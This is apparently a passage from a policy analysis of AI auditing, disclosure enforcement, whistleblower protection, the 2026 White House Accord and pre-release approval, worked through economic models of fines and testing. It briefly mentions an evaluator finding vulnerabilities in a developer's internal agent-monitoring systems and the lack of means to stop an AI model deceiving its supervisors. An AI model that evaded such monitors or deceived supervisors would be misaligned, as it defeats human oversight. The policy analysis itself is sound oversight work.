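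Evaluators with close access can find faults that the company has missed. Charnock and colleagues report that a researcher from METR, an independent evaluator, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR has since assessed the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' permission. An audit like this can affect a model's safeguards even if the public never reads the results.

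A manager who expects an auditor to compare the system card with the logs also has less to gain by leaving out the 40 attempts, and may decide to fix the safeguards instead. But an audit has this effect only if the auditor's job includes looking for missing tests.

### Who pays the auditor

Auditing takes skilled people and a lot of time, and the developer is the obvious customer. Suppose an audit firm earns $2 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If an honest but harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, it costs the firm $3 million on average. A lenient report may cost the firm nothing unless an accident later exposes the mistake.

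Illinois bans auditors from owning shares in the developer, but such a ban doesn't remove this conflict if the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. A regulator could instead assign auditors and pay them from a levy on all large developers. It could also limit how long an auditor keeps one client, or have a government laboratory repeat a sample of the auditor's tests. These measures would cost more, and the regulator might choose a less capable auditor than the developer would.

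The small number of experts makes it harder for auditors to be independent. Since working on the 2026 Carnegie report on SB 53, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that collects developers' reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves spread useful knowledge, but an auditor may hesitate to offend a company that might later hire them.

Bommasani and colleagues want developers to disclose how much time and access they gave outside evaluators, whether they paid them, and whether they restricted what the evaluators could publish. Readers could then give less weight to a favorable report from a paid evaluator who had three days and needed permission to publish. Bommasani and colleagues cite the testing of OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, as a sign that the field needs clearer rules.

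Outside researchers who take no money from developers are more independent, and there are thousands of them, with more varied backgrounds than any company's staff. But if their tests break a company's terms of service, they could lose access or face a lawsuit. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates called for a safe harbor to protect this work. A safe harbor would make released models easier to test, but it would not give outsiders access to a company's logs or internal models.

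### "Trust but verify"

The California working group built its advice around the phrase "trust but verify". Developers know more about their models than anyone else, so the state should require them to publish what they know. They also profit from the models, so someone independent should check their claims.

Bommasani and colleagues support this with two cases in which companies hid what they knew. Tobacco companies paid for public statements that stressed doubt about the harm of smoking while their own research confirmed it. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company described such forecasts as uncertain. These cases are strong evidence that a company will sometimes mislead the public about a serious danger, but weaker evidence that auditors would have prevented the harm, because nobody can observe what would have happened if auditors had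 published the companies' research.

Verification could also affect competition. A developer with strong safeguards gains little by advertising them if a careless rival can make the same claim. If an auditor confirms one claim and rejects the other, customers can tell the companies apart, and the careless one has a reason to improve. Bommasani and colleagues call this a "race to the top". Such a race depends on customers, investors or officials caring about the difference, which is doubtful for catastrophic risks.

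Critics of disclosure call much of it "transparency washing", meaning that companies publish more while nothing else changes. The working group answers that public reports, with clear standards for their contents, let governments, journalists and researchers hold companies to account together. It adds that the state needs a concrete plan to analyze the reports and base decisions on them. This answer is sensible but concedes much of the critics' point, since a state without such a plan could collect many reports without models becoming any safer.

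California is still working out how to use the reports it receives. In the Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues identify three early choices that will shape SB 53's effects: which companies it covers, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials decide which incident reports need attention first. They recommend that the state build up its capacity to evaluate models, ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. They regard SB 53 as a first step that other laws should follow.

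The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation is more critical. It argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that because the law does not strongly require outside verification, the state may enforce it only in fairly egregious cases. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex gives this some support, because critics had to rely on documents that OpenAI had chosen to publish.

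### The White House Accord

The largest American developers have now promised to hire auditors without any law requiring it. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: companies are to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee the other three layers.

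The companies set dates in December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| **By the end of** | **What each company has promised** |
|---|---|
| **December 2026** | To set up its own safety-monitoring team, choose an outside auditor and publish a schedule for introducing technical controls |
| **January 2027** | To adopt minimum standards for the controls and, if possible, have independent directors meet to check its compliance |

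The accord applies to training as well as release, so it covers the internal models that a release-day report misses. But each company will hire its auditor only a month before its minimum standards are due, and the auditor has no deadline to finish. The auditors' findings go to the board committee, so customers and regulators may never see them.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Mascellino reports that President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. A company that hired an auditor and ignored the findings would face no penalty under the accord. It could still be sued if it told the public that the audit had gone well, because California's suit against OpenAI relies on general laws that cover misleading statements.

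### How strict enforcement can reduce testing

A company that is considering whether to hide a bad result weighs what it gains by staying silent against the chance of being caught. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, analyze this choice with clinical trials in mind. Write *π* for what the company earns by hiding the result if nobody finds out, *ρ* for the chance that inspectors find out, and *F* for the fine. A company that publishes a bad result, or that inspectors catch, earns nothing from the product. It therefore reports honestly only if

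*F* ≥ *π*(1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*.

If hiding a result is worth $50 million to an AI developer, inspectors have a 10% chance of catching it, and the developer loses the $50 million if caught, the fine must be at least $450 million to deter hiding it. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be enough only if the chance of detection were above 98%, unless a court counted one concealed result as many violations. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be enough for a company with $20 billion in revenue, which could be fined $600 million.

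Larger fines and more inspections reduce selective reporting, but either can also discourage a company from testing. A company that plans to hide bad results has less reason to test when the expected fine is larger. More inspections also make buyers more confident in a product when inspectors find nothing wrong with it, and a company that never tested benefits from this confidence too.

Dahm and colleagues illustrate the problem with a product that has a 40% chance of being harmless. Each of two potential buyers would gain 500 from the product, and the company would earn 500 from each sale. A harmful product would do 900 worth of harm to the first buyer and 1,400 to the second. The first buyer's expected harm is 540 and the second's is higher, so neither buys without more information. The company can run a free test that has a 60% chance of revealing whether the product is harmful. If the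 company publishes nothing, inspectors examine the product, at a cost that rises with the share of harmful products they detect.

| **Harmful products that inspectors detect** | **Does the company test?** | **Does it hide bad results?** | **Who buys if there is no news?** | **Total value** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | Yes | Yes | Nobody | 480 |
| **9%, with a very high fine** | Yes | No | Nobody | About 440 |
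| **34%** | Yes | No | The first buyer | About 505 |
| **63%** | No | It has none to hide | Both | About 450 |

In the second row, the company becomes honest, but the public gains nothing, because buyers who distrusted its silence weren't going to buy a harmful product anyway. In the third row, the first buyer will buy even if the company says nothing, but the company still tests because a good result would persuade the second. In the last row, both buyers will buy unless they hear bad news, so a test could only reduce sales.

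The third row has the highest total, but its lead is small and depends on the test being free. If the test cost the company more than about 10, a fiftieth of the profit from one sale, inspectors would have to detect so many harmful products to keep the company testing that the total would fall below 480.

More thorough inspection can also require a larger fine. In another of the paper's examples, where high quality earns much more than average quality, the fine needed to keep the company honest rises by about a sixth when the detection rate goes from 50% to 80%. This is because more thorough inspection makes silence more profitable for a company that escapes detection. Once the fine is high enough to keep the company honest, raising it further doesn't discourage testing, because an honest company never pays it.

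The best policy may even leave some results hidden. Dahm and colleagues add a second market where, under the 34% policy, the company tests but hides bad results. Together, the two markets are worth 1,227. Slightly stricter enforcement ends the concealment, but the company also stops testing in the second market, and the total drops to 933. A single AI law would have a similar problem if it covered both cheap, routine tests and exploratory research that a company could easily abandon.

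This is a theoretical possibility, and the paper doesn't estimate how often it occurs. Weak enforcement looks like the more common problem. American law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day for failing to publish clinical trial results, but the AllTrials campaign, which the paper quotes, says the regulator rarely imposes them. The example also covers only harm to buyers. When outsiders bear most of the harm, buyers give a company little reason to test, so there is less testing for strict enforcement to discourage.

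### Lawsuits, whistleblowers and protection for honest companies

Liability for harm gives a company a stronger reason to repair a model than a fine for concealment does. The company can avoid the fine by publishing a bad result and releasing the model anyway, but it can avoid damages only by preventing the harm or escaping blame for it. However, liability works slowly. Scientists had good evidence in the 1950s that smoking caused lung cancer, but the largest American tobacco companies didn't settle with the states until 1998. They had to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the next 25 years, according to Bommasani and colleagues. A fine for hiding research could have come decades earlier if the law had required the companies to publish it.

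Whistleblowers make both penalties more effective by raising the chance of detection, without the cost of more inspectors. If employees' reports increased the chance of catching the developer in the earlier example from 10% to 50%, the fine needed to keep it honest would drop from $450 million to $50 million.

Many whistleblower laws protect only people who report a breach of the law, so an employee who revealed that a company had broken its own safety policy might have no protection. SB 53 narrows this gap by making it illegal for a large developer to break its published framework, but warnings about dangers outside the framework could still be unprotected. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that lawmakers consider protecting good-faith warnings about a wider range of risks. They also ask whether to cover contractors, whom a law limited to employees would leave out. Stronger protection can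 also make a company more reluctant to test, as in Lee's model.

Protecting companies that report bad results has the opposite effect on testing. Suppose publishing a bad result would cost the developer $50 million, including $30 million in legal penalties that the state waives for companies that report promptly. The developer then saves only $20 million by hiding the result, so with a 10% chance of detection, the fine needed to deter hiding falls from $450 million to $180 million. The developer also has more reason to run the test, because a bad result would cost it less.

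Aviation has a milder version of this, in which NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the American aviation regulator so that people can report dangerous mistakes without publicizing them. An AI law could similarly promise not to penalize a developer for a fault that it reports and repairs before release. If the protection also covered harm from models released with unrepaired faults, a developer could avoid penalties by reporting a fault instead of making the model safer.

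### Disclosure, required tests and approval

The earlier pricing example can show what stronger rules add. A model is equally likely to be safe or to cause $0.80 of expected harm to each user. A test costs $0.05 per potential buyer. If the test finds a problem, the developer can fix it for $0.10. The table gives the total value per potential buyer, counting buyers, the developer and everyone else.

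| **Rule** | **Buyers bear all the harm** | **Buyers bear $0.20 and outsiders $0.60** |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure only** | Developer tests and repairs: $0.275 | Developer doesn't test: $0.169 |
| **Disclosure and a required test** | Same: $0.275 | Developer tests but doesn't repair: $0.138 |
| **Approval only for safe models** | Same, minus the cost of review | Developer tests and repairs: $0.275, minus the cost of review |

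When buyers bear all the harm, disclosure is enough and a stronger rule only adds costs. If outsiders bear most of it, the developer has no reason to test, so disclosure fails. Requiring a test in that case makes matters slightly worse. The developer pays for the test, learns that the model is risky and sells it anyway, because repairing it would still cost slightly more than it would add to profit.

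A required test is still useful if someone can act on the result. Here too, a small expected fine or damages bill would make the repair worthwhile, and the total would rise to $0.275. A testing mandate can therefore give courts and regulators the evidence they need, even if buyers ignore it. But someone has to enforce the mandate. Dahm and colleagues note that American drug companies have often failed to run trials that regulators required after approving a drug.

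Approval before release gives developers the strongest incentive, because they earn nothing until they prove that the model is safe enough. A developer that delays a release on its own may lose customers to a less careful competitor, but an approval rule makes both wait. In the example, approval is better than disclosure if the review costs less than about $0.11 per potential buyer, including the costs of delay and of wrongly rejecting models.

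That condition might be hard to meet. An approval rule needs a standard, and there is no agreement on how much risk of a catastrophe is acceptable or how to measure it. When the US government required seat belts in 1968, carmakers already had a proven device, since Volvo had introduced the modern three-point belt nine years earlier. Nothing comparable exists to stop an AI model from deceiving its supervisors. A regulator with poor tests could give dangerous models an official endorsement, or block safe ones and deprive people of their benefits. Large companies can also afford long reviews better than small ones, and may lobby for rules that keep competitors out.

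The federal government has chosen a much weaker form of review. An executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 asks companies to give officials early access to their models. The administration cut the voluntary review period from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Officials have no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Their warning could still persuade a company to wait, and 30 days is long enough to add a filter or restrict access, though probably not to rebuild the model.

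A binding approval rule that applied only at release would still let a developer use an unapproved model for its own research indefinitely, and slow approval would give it more reason to do so. To cover internal use, the law would need separate rules, with inspectors who could enter the company and see which models were running.
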